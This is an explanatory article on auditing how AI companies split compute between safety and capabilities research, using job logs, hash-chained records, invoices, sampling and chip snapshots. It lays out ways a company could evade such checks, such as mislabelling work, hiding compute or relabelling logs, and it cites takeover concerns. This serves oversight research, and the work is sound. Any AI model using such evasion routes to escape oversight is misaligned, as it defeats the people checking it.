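If safety research followed the same formula, which nobody has shown, doubling a team's compute without adding staff would speed up its work by about 37 percent. If compute mattered less to safety research, with an exponent of only 0.2, the gain would be 15 percent. Raising safety's share of compute from 6 to 12 percent would then not double the pace of the work, and hiring might help more. This is a reasonable defence of a company whose safety researchers have all the chips they can use, but not of one whose researchers keep asking for more. A company that relies on this argument could publish the share of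 its research staff who work on safety alongside the share of compute.

Nathan Calvin, who has challenged Anthropic over its policy positions, complains that the company uses a lot of compute internally to accelerate AI research, in a list that thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. For this criticism, the total amount of compute matters more than the safety share. If research and development compute triples while the safety share stays at 6 percent, the compute for safety teams triples, but so does the compute for all other research and development.

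### What embedded evaluators could check

Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Their tasks would include monitoring metrics like the 6 percent figure. OpenAI made a similar commitment and began its pilot with four organisations in November.

Evaluators so far appear to have less access than the companies promised. In a follow-up to his essay on slowing development, Amodei lists embedded evaluators with employee-like access among the elements of good legislation. Zvi Mowshowitz, discussing the essay in his newsletter thezvi, calls the original commitment excellent but writes that the companies are not giving evaluators full employee access. He attributes this to how expensive and annoying it is to let outsiders in while protecting intellectual property.

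The restriction would affect checks of how jobs were classified more than checks of the arithmetic. An evaluator could recompute the 6 percent figure from the job accounting for 13 to 20 July and Anthropic's list of the jobs it counted as safety. The company could replace project names with codes, since the calculation doesn't require them. To check the classification, the evaluator would need research plans and code, which a company most wants to keep from people who may also work with its competitors.

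METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published an assessment of Anthropic's research in November. According to Tadepalli's summary, METR estimated that the company's AI research and development had accelerated over the past year and that AI was responsible for 80 percent of the acceleration. Tadepalli objects that Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to expand its research compute at the same time, and calculates that AI's part falls below half once the model includes this. Outsiders would need Anthropic's total research and development compute over time to settle the disagreement, and that total is also the denominator of the 6 percent.

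Anthropic's audited accounts will provide another source for the denominator. The company has filed an S-1, the registration statement that a company submits to the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the public, which must include audited accounts. An evaluator could compare the spending on compute in those accounts with the GPU-hours in Anthropic's logs, after allowing for prices, idle chips and hardware that the company owns.

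## Job accounting at public supercomputing centres

For years, public supercomputing centres have published the share of machine time that went to each programme. They calculate these shares from scheduler records like those AI companies keep. The US Department of Energy has two leadership computing facilities, at Oak Ridge and Argonne national laboratories, which give researchers time on some of the world's fastest computers. Their reports show how well job accounting can support a claim about shares when the organisation making it has little reason to cheat.

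### From one job to a project's total

Slurm's command for printing job records is called sacct. SchedMD's *sacct*, the manual page for it, lists more than a hundred fields, but a count of hours needs only a few. An invented record from an AI company's cluster could look like this:

| Field | Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| JobID | 48213 | Number of the job |
| User | mlopez | Person who submitted it |
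| Account | interp | Project that Slurm charges |
| WCKey | probe-study | Optional label |
| AllocTRES | gres/gpu=256 | Hardware allocated to the job |
| Start | 2026-03-03T09:00 | Time the job began |
| End | 2026-03-03T21:30 | Time the job finished |
| State | COMPLETED | Outcome |

The job held 256 GPUs for 12.5 hours, so Slurm charges 3,200 GPU-hours to the account "interp". As SchedMD's *Accounting and Resource Limits* explains, Slurm keeps a list of each account's users, and the operator can make it reject jobs from anyone not on that list. This check is off by default.

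A project's total for a period is the sum, over all its jobs, of

g × (min(e, T₂) − max(s, T₁)),

where g is the number of GPUs, s and e are the job's start and end, and T₁ and T₂ are the start and end of the period. The minimum and maximum cut off any running time outside the period. Suppose "interp" had four jobs in the week that began on Monday 2 March.

| Job | GPUs | Hours within the week | GPU-hours |
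|---|---|---|---|
| The job above | 256 | 12.5 | 3,200 |
| A long evaluation | 64 | 30 | 1,920 |
| A job from Sunday 18:00 to Monday 06:00 | 128 | 6 | 768 |
| A job that failed after 2.5 hours, went back into the queue and then ran for 5 | 512 | 7.5 | 3,840 |
| Total | | | 9,728 |

Adding up sacct's default output would give 9,216 GPU-hours. The command counts the full running time of the job that began on Sunday, which adds 768 GPU-hours from the week before. It also shows only the latest record of a requeued job, which leaves out the 1,280 GPU-hours of the failed attempt. SchedMD documents an option to correct each problem, so an auditor would have to ask which options the company used.

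Most centres total their jobs automatically. Slurm's reporting tool, sreport, uses hourly, daily and monthly totals that Slurm compiles in the background. NOAA, the US agency for weather and oceans, tells users of its supercomputers how to total hours by project with sreport. These totals can differ from those calculated with sacct, Slurm's command for listing individual jobs. In *Getting usage reporting from sacct/sreport*, Thomas (2023) quotes a reply explaining that sreport counts reserved hours and sacct doesn't.

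Many centres also use XDMoD, a tool the University at Buffalo developed with money from the US National Science Foundation. It loads scheduler logs into a database and charts usage by project, user, machine or field of science. This makes the figures much easier to inspect, but XDMoD takes account names from the logs as they are, so a job charged to the wrong account also appears under that account in the charts.

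### Frontier's hours in 2024

Oak Ridge divides the time on Frontier, its largest machine, among three programmes. INCITE (Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment) supports very large research projects from anywhere in the world. The ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC) is named after the department's office for Advanced Scientific Computing Research. Under the third, the facility's director awards the remaining time, mostly in smaller amounts. Abraham, Abston and colleagues (2025) report the target shares and the node-hours delivered (a node is one of the machine's servers) in *High-Performance Computing Facility 2024 Operational Assessment*. The percentages in the last two columns are calculated from their figures.

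| Programme | Target | Node-hours delivered | Share of the three programmes | Share of all node-hours used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INCITE | 60% | 43,394,129 | 62.9% | 59.9% |
| ALCC | 30% | 18,785,422 | 27.2% | 25.9% |
| Director's discretionary | 10% | 6,773,090 | 9.8% | 9.3% |

Jobs on Frontier used 72,453,223 node-hours, or 86.66 percent of the 83,607,613 available. The three programmes used 68,952,641 of the node-hours consumed. Most of the remaining 3.5 million presumably went to staff and vendors, whose jobs Oak Ridge counts in the machine's utilisation but not in the programme shares. Because the report gives these totals, readers can choose which one to use when calculating shares.

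Elsewhere in the same report, the shares are 61.8, 28.1 and 10.1 percent. The figures probably differ because they have different cut-off dates. Oak Ridge lets INCITE projects that are ending run for a thirteenth month, and by 31 January 2025 it had delivered 112 percent of the hours awarded for 2024. The 43.4 million node-hours in the table are also 112 percent of that award, so they seem to include some hours from January 2025.

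The report has a larger inconsistency for Summit, an older machine that Oak Ridge retired in November 2024. It gives a total of 29,932,793 node-hours for Summit's programmes, but the rows above that total add up to 21,538,102, and all jobs on the machine used only 23,735,169. The percentages in the table match the sum of the rows, so the total is probably a mistake. Readers can catch such mistakes because Oak Ridge publishes the rows as well as the total.

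The report answers questions that the department's computing office sets for its operational assessments of the facility. One question covers whether the division of time among the three programmes followed the office's published policy, whether the discretionary awards were reasonable, and how the facility dealt with projects that used too much or too little. It does not cover whether the job records are genuine. The office also receives monthly and quarterly reports.

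The targets have changed over time. OLCF, the Oak Ridge facility, reported a split for 2021 of roughly 60 percent for INCITE, 20 percent for ALCC and 20 percent for discretionary projects. ALCF, the Argonne facility, reported that in 2024 its Polaris machine delivered about 2.56 million node-hours to INCITE (62 percent), 0.60 million to ALCC (15 percent) and 0.97 million to discretionary projects (23 percent).

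Operators also steer usage towards a target during the year. INCITE projects on Frontier were slightly behind target for much of 2024, so from October Oak Ridge let projects use 125 percent of their awards before applying the job-priority penalties that usually start once an award is used up. An AI company with a target for safety research could adjust job priorities in the same way, if its safety teams had enough experiments to run.

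### Why the centres' figures are credible

A job counts towards INCITE if it ran under an account with an INCITE award, whatever the code did. People outside the project judge the purpose of the work before it receives an award. According to INCITE (2026), panels of international experts, one for each scientific discipline, assess the proposals over four months, and each computing facility checks whether the project is technically ready. In the latest round, applicants submitted 143 proposals and requested more than 141 million node-hours on three machines.

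INCITE then publishes each award with its title, its lead researcher, a summary and the hours on each machine. Gaute Hagen of Oak Ridge, for example, received 1,000,000 node-hours on Frontier, 1,200,000 on Aurora and 200,000 on Polaris for research on nuclear structure and reactions. If the operator charged somebody else's jobs to Hagen's project, his balance would fall and he would have good reason to complain.

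Oak Ridge gains little by mislabelling hours. It serves researchers under all three programmes, and the office that oversees it would question a missed target. It would most likely be tempted to let the discretionary share grow, since it chooses those projects itself, but Abraham and colleagues list every one of them in an appendix. Reviewers can still misjudge what a project will do, and researchers can depart from their proposals. In either case, the hours would count towards the programme that made the award.

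An auditor can check some usage figures without judging what each job was for. Oak Ridge aims for at least 35 percent of the node-hours used on Frontier to go to jobs that occupy at least a fifth of the machine, and in 2024 the share was 57.55 percent. The log includes each job's size, so an auditor who had it could recalculate this share in minutes. The share of computing used for safety research would be as easy to check only if someone had first decided, for each account, whether its work was safety research.

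### What is different at an AI company

At an AI company, a project can change direction within weeks, and no outside panel has approved its purpose. A team might start by studying why a model gives false answers, find a training method that reduces them, and end up tuning the next product. If the team keeps using the same account, Slurm will charge all of the computing time to the original project.

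The labels that staff choose have the same weakness. The operator can restrict which labels a person may use, but someone who works on both safety and products needs the labels for both. According to SchedMD, Slurm can also store the script that started each job if the operator switches this on. A reviewer could then see which program ran and with what settings, which is better evidence of purpose than the label.

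The incentives also differ. A company that has promised a minimum amount of computing power for safety research benefits from labelling jobs generously as safety work. Its safety team has less reason to object than Hagen would, unless the extra jobs reduce what the team can run itself. This incentive can affect borderline decisions without anyone falsifying a record.

Job accounting works least well for research done by calling a shared model. Researchers and AI agents send requests to a model that an infrastructure team keeps running for the whole company. The scheduler records one long job under that team's account. Only the model's request log records who used it, usually as a count of tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. At a company with tens of thousands of agents, such as Anthropic, these requests could use a large part of research compute.

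To convert tokens into GPU-hours, an auditor has to divide up the shared job. Suppose 1,000 GPUs serve the model for a week, which takes 168,000 GPU-hours, and that the model reads 800 billion tokens and writes 100 billion. Safety researchers account for 80 billion of the tokens read and 2 billion of those written. Their share of all tokens is 9.1 percent, or about 15,300 GPU-hours. But writing a token usually takes more computation than reading one. If it takes five times as much, the share is

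(80 + 5 × 2) ÷ (800 + 5 × 100) = 6.9%,

or about 11,600 GPU-hours. The real ratio depends on the model and the length of the texts, so the company would have to measure it and state it in advance. In their plan for audited compute disclosures, Dean and Larsen propose a log format designed for AI companies.

### Rules against creative counting

Stephen Casper, Luke Bailey and Tim Schreier proposed rules for such choices in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*. The rules are meant for laws that apply only to models whose development exceeds a threshold of cost or compute. They expect some developers to try to keep their total under the threshold by moving work into whatever category the rules exempt.

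Casper, Bailey and Schreier give the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with reported direct development costs of less than 6 million dollars. That figure left out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model that DeepSeek had used to improve V3. They would therefore count everything a developer spends on a project, including discarded versions, generating training data, and training models used to teach other models. They criticise guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, because these would let developers leave out repeated computations and abandoned branches.

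They make an exception for work done only to reduce risks to society, such as filtering child abuse material out of training data, teaching a model to refuse criminal requests, or testing it for dangers to national security. Without the exception, a threshold could penalise this work. If a law applied from 10²⁶ operations, a developer at 9.8 × 10²⁵ could stay below the threshold by skipping tests that need another 5 × 10²⁴.

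The exception applies only if the work does not also make the model more capable. The three are aware of "safetywashing", in which a developer presents capabilities research as safety research. They want an itemised report that gives a justification for each exemption that an auditor can examine, and that explains any estimates. They accept that grey areas will remain and leave the detailed standards to others.

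A minimum share for safety research, like a threshold with this exception, would reward a developer for keeping the total small and labelling more of the work as safety. A developer subject to both rules should therefore have to use the same records for both, so that an auditor can compare the claims. The amount claimed under the exception should normally be smaller than the amount counted towards the minimum share, because the exception covers only work on developing models and excludes anything that also improves them.

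The same three authors recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute, partly because each figure can reveal errors or fraud in the other. A developer that buys services from an outside provider may not know how much compute they used, but it will have the invoice.

### Making a log hard to rewrite

Slurm's accounting database does little to stop the organisation that runs it from changing the records. A SchedMD presentation (2012) explains that people with operator rights can add, modify and remove any object in the database, such as a user or an account. Staff can edit the comments on a job after it has finished, and many operators delete old records to keep the database small. SchedMD also warns that Slurm starts to drop records if the database is out of service for too long. This is all reasonable for running a cluster, but an auditor who arrives a year later may not see the records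 as they were when the jobs ran.

Append-only storage allows new entries but prevents anyone from changing or deleting old ones for a fixed period. If someone charged a job to the wrong project, they add a correction, and both entries remain. An auditor can then see how many jobs the company moved into the safety account after they had run, and when it moved them. The protection is weaker if the company controls the storage, because it could replace the records with a new copy.

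A cryptographic hash deals with that weakness. It is a short string that a computer calculates from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same hash when the function is a sound one. To protect a growing log, the company can chain the hashes:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, rₙ),

where H is the hash function, rₙ is the newest record and hₙ₋₁ is the hash after the record before it. Each hash depends on all earlier records. The company sends the latest one to an outsider every night, such as an audit firm, and with the common function SHA-256 this is a string of 64 characters that does not reveal what is in the log. When the auditor later receives the full log, they recalculate the chain and compare the result with the deposited strings.

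If a company deposits hashes of its job records every night, it cannot later relabel old jobs without the auditor noticing, for example to raise a quarter's safety share from 4 percent to the 5 percent it had promised. If it arranges the hashes in a tree, it can also show the auditor one record out of a million and prove with about 20 hashes that the record was in the log, while keeping the others private.

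Append-only storage and deposited hashes mainly protect the accuracy of records, and only against later changes. They also lock the labels, so an auditor who checks the classification can be sure the company didn't choose them after seeing the result. A record that was false when the company wrote it will pass every hash check, and a job the company never logged has no hash. An auditor needs outside evidence, such as signed hardware records or other companies' documents, to test what went into the log.

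### Matching the log with inventories and bills

Reconciliation means comparing two independent records of the same thing and explaining every difference, as accountants do with a company's cash book and its bank statement. For compute, its main use is to check that the records are complete. A cluster's log must account for every hour of every chip, whether the chip was working, reserved, idle or out of service. If the log covers 10,000 GPUs and the company's chip inventory lists 12,000, then 336,000 GPU-hours are missing from the log each week. Delivery notes and the supplier's sales records can show whether the inventory is complete.

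Cloud invoices are stronger evidence, because the provider has a financial interest in billing every hour. If a company is billed $4 million for a week at $2 per GPU-hour, it rented 2,000,000 GPU-hours. If its log shows only 1,680,000, the other 320,000 need explaining. The gap may be harmless, since a contract can also charge for storage, networking, or reserved chips that nobody switched on. Invoices that list start and end times for each machine also offer some check on the log's accuracy.

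Electricity bills put an upper limit on how much hardware can have been running. At nearly 13 megawatts, the example cluster uses at most 2,142 megawatt-hours in a week, or 2,570 if cooling and other equipment add 20 percent. A bill for 2,800 megawatt-hours would mean that the building contains something else that uses as much power as about 110 more servers, or nearly 900 chips. A bill below 2,570 megawatt-hours would not rule out unlisted chips, because idle chips draw much less power. If the listed chips were not busy all week, several hundred unlisted ones could run without pushing the total above that maximum.

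An auditor can do all this without seeing any research, which makes it easier for a company to accept but no help with classification.

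## Dean and Larsen's plan for audited compute disclosures

An AI company that had reconciled its logs with its bills could still choose its own categories for reporting compute. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a standard report. Each company would log every workload it runs, sort the log into a few categories and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would then verify the totals.

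Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen want these reports mainly as a way to slow the development of more capable AI. Larsen and Dean (2026) announced the plan under the same title on the AI Futures Project's blog. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap on capabilities research, starting in January 2027, would delay the "intelligence explosion" (a period in which AI systems improve AI very quickly) by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover and want governments to use it to prepare something more durable. The plan therefore has to measure capabilities research well, and it measures safety research as a by-product.

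A week earlier, Lifland (2026) had made the case for such reports on the same blog, in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*. Lifland gives the auditor two tasks. One is to check that the compute the auditor can see is split as the company claims, which covers both accuracy and classification. The other is to check that the company has no hidden compute, which covers completeness. Lifland considers publication desirable but less necessary than verification.

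### What the log would contain

Every entry in Dean and Larsen's log gives the GPU-hours a workload used. The other fields depend on which of four types the workload belongs to.

| Field | Research and development | External inference | Internal inference | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Owner of the job | Customer's key or login | Key | Owner |
| Chip type and time window | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
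| Model | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data | Code and datasets | Tokens | Tokens | Tokens |
| Transcript | No | Yes, with exceptions | Yes, with exceptions | Yes, with exceptions |
| Whether it feeds into training | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Links to other workloads | Jobs and agents it started, and the agent that started it | None | Research jobs it launched | Workloads it monitors |

External inference means running models to answer customers' requests. Internal inference covers the company's own use of its models, including evaluations, coding agents and a model's practice attempts during reinforcement learning. Monitoring means running models that watch other workloads. The exceptions for transcripts concern "zero data retention", an arrangement in which the AI company does not keep the text a user sends and receives.

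An ordinary scheduler log contains little beyond the first two rows. The code and datasets give a reviewer something to judge besides a label. One of Dean and Larsen's invented entries is a research job of 96,000 GPU-hours that ran a program called train.py on a dataset called web-mix-v9. Those names suggest that the job trained a model on web text, and the reviewer could open the program to check.

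The links address a weakness of job accounting described above, that a scheduler records a shared model as one long job no matter who uses it. For example, an employee might ask a coding agent to run experiments. The agent uses 50 GPU-hours of inference and launches two jobs, one of 4,000 GPU-hours that improves a training method and one of 1,000 that tests whether a model deceives its users. The log connects all three entries, so a reviewer can see what the 50 hours were for. Dean and Larsen count inference that supports capabilities research as capabilities research, which would probably include all 50 hours here.

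Logging each workload also addresses an objection to checking only totals. The LessWrong essay *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that knowing the fraction of compute that goes to training rather than inference would not be enough to catch covert AI development, and it calls for evidence about individual workloads. Dean and Larsen's log has that detail, but the company writes the log itself. The essay also assumes a harder case than a company audit, since the two sides may be hostile states with the best hackers in the world.

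### The example disclosure

The company turns the log into a report in three steps. It first converts hours on different chips into one unit, such as H100-equivalents, and publishes the conversion ratios. It then classifies the workloads as capabilities or non-capabilities, partly with AI and partly by hand. Finally, it estimates idle compute, which includes spare machines, downtime and new racks not yet in use.

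The result would be a short list of percentages. Dean and Larsen give an example for a company that is not slowing down, and a second version of it after compute has moved away from capabilities research.

| Category | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, output later used in training | 2% | 1% |
| Safeguard classifiers, which check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
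| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Non-capabilities research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The 1 percent in the last column is what remains after adding up the other categories. Dean and Larsen count output later used in training as part of capabilities, so the capabilities total is 66 percent before the change and 20 percent after it.

Of the 46 percentage points of compute that leave capabilities work, 32 go to customers, 7 to safeguard classifiers and 7 to non-capabilities research. Non-capabilities research thus grows from 4 to 11 percent of all compute, a little less than threefold. Its share of research and development compute grows more than sixfold, from 5.9 to 37 percent, because research and development shrinks from 68 to 30 percent of all compute. A company that reported only the second increase would seem to have expanded its safety research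 far more than it had.

The 4 percent is also only an approximate measure of safety research. Dean and Larsen count work as capabilities research if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. Anthropic used a looser rule for its September figure, counting work as capabilities research when it advanced both equally. A project that is four-fifths safety would count as safety for Anthropic and as capabilities research for Dean and Larsen. The 4 percent could also include research that advances neither, such as a study of which professions use a chatbot. A company would have to exclude such projects before claiming 4 percent for safety.

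The example resembles a real company, Anthropic, which spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Of that, $2.38 billion, or 27 percent, went to serving customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude cost at most $640 million, which leaves at least 66 percent for training, research and internal use.

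These accounts help convert Anthropic's safety figure, 6 percent of research and development compute in one July week, into a share of all compute. If research and development took between 66 and 73 percent of all compute, safety work took between 4.0 and 4.4 percent. The conversion is rough because the accounts are in dollars over six months, the 6 percent is for compute over a week, and Anthropic may have left some internal use out of its research total.

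Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and Tom's Hardware notes that the company does not disclose how it decides the split. An accountant can check the $8.95 billion figure against invoices, but the 27 percent figure depends on how Anthropic assigned shared machines to customers and researchers. A log like the one Dean and Larsen propose would let an auditor recalculate the percentage.

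### The error of about 6 percent

Dean and Larsen published quickly because they consider the situation urgent, and they write that they are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal. They argue that the baseline method alone is not robust enough to verify a slowdown. A binding cap would put companies under heavy pressure to evade it.

Dean and Larsen's diagram of the process marks seven kinds of attack. Five target the logging. The other two, external compute and misclassified capabilities work, come later, when the company converts and classifies the hours, so even a perfect log would not prevent them. These two are among the attacks that worry Dean and Larsen most, partly because both can happen without anyone deliberately lying.

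External compute is a problem because useful research can happen outside the company's own research budget. The AI Futures Project gives the example of an outside firm that uses an AI company's model to generate training data and then sends the data back. The log would record this as customer use. Lifland mentions the reverse case, in which a company does its research with another developer's model, so the computation runs on that developer's machines. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data.

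If 5 of the 19 percentage points attributed to customers were really research by an outside firm for the AI company, capabilities work would take 71 percent of compute instead of 66, but safety research would stay at 4 percent. Misclassifying other work as safety research would inflate that 4 percent, so it is the more serious problem for an auditor who only wants to know how much safety research a company does.

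Dean and Larsen claim that additional measures could limit the error to about 6 percent, even under significant adversarial pressure. In their one-sentence summary of this claim, they do not say what the 6 percent is a percentage of, and that determines how useful the plan would be for checking the share of compute that goes to safety research.

| Base of the 6 percent | Error in points of all compute | Possible true value of a reported 4% |
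|---|---|---|
| All compute | 6 | 0 to 10% |
| Research and development compute (68%) | 4.1 | 0 to 8.1% |
| The category itself (4%) | 0.24 | 3.8 to 4.2% |

The first reading seems the most likely, because the plan is meant to enforce a cap on capabilities research as a share of a company's compute, and an error from hidden machines only makes sense as a share of the total. An error of 6 percentage points would be tolerable for enforcing that cap. A company that reported 15 percent for capabilities research might really be at 21 percent, still far below the 66 percent in the example.

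The same error would be larger than a typical safety share, so the auditor could not tell a company that uses 4 percent of its compute for safety research from one that uses none. To prove that it had met a minimum of 5 percent, a company would have to report 11 percent. A report of 20 percent, the share that OpenAI pledged, would only establish that the company had used at least 14 percent. Another part of the plan allows the auditor to do better by examining the safety compute directly.

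### Thirty projects drawn at random

Each report would describe a random sample of non-capabilities projects, for example 30. The company or its auditor would pick them in proportion to compute, so a project that used twice as many GPU-hours would be twice as likely to appear. This weighting suits a claim about compute because an error in a large project distorts the total more than an error in a small one.

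If a fraction p of the compute in the category is mislabelled, and a reader recognises every mislabelled project that comes up, the chance that n independent draws all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

| Mislabelled share of the category | Chance that 30 draws miss it | Draws needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1% | 14 |
| 10% | 4% | 29 |
| 5% | 21% | 59 |
| 1% | 74% | 299 |

Thirty draws are therefore about right to test whether a tenth of the category is mislabelled. If all 30 projects are labelled correctly, an auditor can conclude with 95 percent confidence that less than 9.5 percent of the category is mislabelled. If the company reported that the category used 4 percent of all its compute, the true share would then be at least 3.6 percent, provided that the total is correct and the log is true. If one of the 30 projects is mislabelled, the best estimate is that about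 3 percent of the category is mislabelled, but the auditor could not exclude 15 percent.

The formula optimistically assumes that readers recognise every bad case. If they recognise only half, the effective value of p halves. The chance of missing bad cases that make up a tenth of the category then rises from 4 to 21 percent, and for a twentieth it rises from 21 to 47 percent. Members of the public would see only short descriptions written by the company, so they would probably miss more bad cases than an auditor who had the code.

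Large projects make the sample less useful in another way. If one project uses a quarter of the category's compute, it will take up seven or eight of the 30 draws on average. The auditor judges that project only once, so drawing it again does not correct a wrong judgement. Two reports contain 60 draws, enough for a 95 percent chance of finding mislabelled work that makes up a twentieth of the category's compute. But if the same projects are still running, the second report's sample will mostly repeat the first.

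Mixed projects are even harder to check. A team might spend a tenth of its GPU-hours on tuning a product and the rest on safety research. The project's description would still be broadly true, so sampling even a thousand projects would not reveal the product work. Sampling individual workloads from the log would reveal it, because each entry lists its own code and data. The published descriptions could still cover whole projects, which are easier for outsiders to understand.

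The auditor should draw the sample of projects, and only after the company has locked its log, for instance by depositing hashes as described above. Otherwise the company could correct the labels of only the chosen projects. A large company could afford this work. If a specialist needs a day for each project, checking 30 projects every two weeks would keep three people busy full-time, and checking 59 would need six.

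Dean and Larsen do not ask for a similar sample of the work labelled as capabilities research. This makes sense for a cap, since a company that labels safety work this way only makes its own figures look worse. But it means the reports would test only whether the 4 percent is too high, not whether it is too low.

### What an auditor would need to see

To repeat the classification, an auditor would need the log, the rules that people and AI systems used to sort it, and the code and data behind the sampled entries. Interviews with researchers would help with unclear cases. To look for hidden compute, the auditor would need the inventories and bills described above. Checking for external compute would also require the company's contracts with outside data suppliers.

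Outside estimates are of little help in detecting chips missing from a company's log. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that its figures cover the compute each of five developers uses, including rented chips, which is the right quantity to compare with a log. But an estimate would have to be accurate to within 10 percent to show that a tenth of a fleet was missing, and outside estimates are much less accurate than that for a laboratory that shares chips with its parent company.

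How much an auditor can conclude depends on how much the company reveals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which express how confident a reader can be in an auditor's findings about the most advanced AI developers.

At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mainly cover a particular system. AAL-1 corresponds to current best practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI. They want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. At that level, auditors have access to more confidential information, depend less on the company's statements, and examine the company as a whole. At AAL-4, auditors can rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, for technical and organisational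 reasons.

An auditor who only recalculated the percentages from the company's database would probably stay at AAL-1. One who sampled workloads, read their code, interviewed staff and compared the log with invoices would seem closer to AAL-2. Brundage and colleagues' proposal already covers most of this work, since it lists compute allocation, governance records and staff interviews among the information that auditors should be able to get.

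Ruling out that a determined company had hidden a significant amount of compute would require AAL-4. Dean and Larsen are more optimistic, since they believe that extra measures could keep the error near 6 percent even under strong pressure. The two views are compatible if "significant" means less than 6 percent of compute. The threshold might well be higher for the capabilities cap, but it has to be lower for a safety share of 4 percent, which is smaller than the error itself. Checking a small safety share when a company is willing to deceive therefore probably requires a level of assurance that nobody can yet provide.

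Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to set the criteria themselves where they can, not just confirm an approach the company chose. Under Dean and Larsen's plan, the company first classifies its own workloads. An auditor who accepted the company's definition of capabilities research could confirm that the company had applied it consistently and still endorse a misleading figure.

Brundage and colleagues suggest protecting intellectual property by showing the most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Alternatively, an AI system could analyse material that the auditors are not allowed to see and give them a summary. This would work better for sorting workloads than for settling disputes about them, since the auditors would have to trust the summary.

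The embedded evaluators whom Amodei proposed in September would have some of the necessary access. According to the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, they would have access to a company's internal systems, training processes and safety practices, which should be enough to judge whether an experiment was safety research. But most employees cannot see leases and supplier contracts, so evaluators with an ordinary researcher's access would need the finance department's help to look for missing compute.

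### Why the report should carry legal liability

Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the report where false statements can be punished. Companies would first include it in the safety framework that California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires from certain developers. As soon as possible, they would move it to somewhere with "real liability", such as financial disclosures or a regulation with serious penalties.

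A chief executive who signs a statement that could lead to a lawsuit wants to know whether it is true, so Dean and Larsen expect that executives and boards would order their own checks. Those checks could be more thorough than an outsider's, because the people making them know the projects and can question anyone at the company.

They also want each report to state that the company is not using external compute for capabilities research or filing such research under other headings. Otherwise, a company could publish accurate totals and leave out an arrangement with an outside firm. If the statement were required, hiding the arrangement would mean making a false statement, which is much easier to punish than an omission.

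Dean and Larsen accept that executives might still lie, and that staff might conspire without their leaders' knowledge. They also worry about Goodharting, in which people work towards a measure until it no longer reflects what it was meant to measure. If a team leader knows that non-capabilities research has to reach 11 percent, she may describe a borderline project as safety research and sincerely believe that it is. Liability does little to prevent this, because she isn't lying. The published sample of projects is a better defence, because people with no stake in the number can dispute how the projects were classified.

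Financial disclosures are also limited because securities law mainly covers misstatements that would matter to a reasonable investor. Whether an AI company uses 27 or 40 percent of its compute to serve customers clearly matters to investors, but it is less obvious that they would care whether it uses 3 or 4 percent for safety research.

California has begun to regulate the auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two laws from September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405. From 2029, anyone who audits an AI company's controls for compliance with state law must register. The governor has since ordered the state to move some of the laws' deadlines up by about a year. Auditors may not audit a company if they have an interest in it that could impair their objectivity, and they may not review their own earlier work. They must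 keep their reports for at least ten years.

The California laws do not require any company to get an audit, though one of them lets an audit reduce a company's liability for harm. They would probably apply to an audit of compute reports only if state law required such reports. Dean and Larsen's first step, putting the report into the SB 53 framework, could therefore also bring the auditor under these independence rules.

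Fist, Khan and colleagues would probably not require companies to report how they divide their compute. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they urge companies to share much more about how they automate their research, but they oppose legal mandates for most of it. They would limit compulsory public disclosure to how companies manage risks, and they want to avoid creating a regulator whose powers could be misused.

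A company that voluntarily reports its safety share in a financial filing can be liable if the figure is false. But companies with a low share would have little reason to report it, so investors and the public would mostly see figures from companies with a high share.

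## Checking training records by re-running samples

Each entry in the log that Dean and Larsen propose names a workload's code and data, but the company writes the entry. An auditor can test an entry by re-running part of the workload and comparing the result with the recorded one. Researchers developed this method, called re-execution, to check whether companies or countries obey limits on training very large models, but a fabricated safety experiment would fail the same test.

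### Snapshots, transcripts and a register of chips

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way for governments to find out whether anyone has used large numbers of AI chips for a training run that breaks agreed rules. (Chinchilla is a large language model from 2022.) The scheme assumes that developers will cheat only if they can still appear to comply.

During training, every chip holds part of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. At random moments, the chip's firmware, its built-in control software, pauses the work, copies those weights to storage and saves a hash of the copy where the owner cannot change it. The timing must be random because an owner who knew the schedule could load other weights just before each snapshot. For the calculations, Shavit assumes one snapshot per chip every ten days on average.

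The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, containing the settings (including the random seed), the training data in the order it was used, and checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights saved at intervals. Governments track chips from factory to buyer and keep a register of owners. Inspectors pick chips from the register at random, check their serial numbers, read the hashes stored on them and look for signs of tampering. A developer that hid some of its chips would risk an inspector asking to see one of them.

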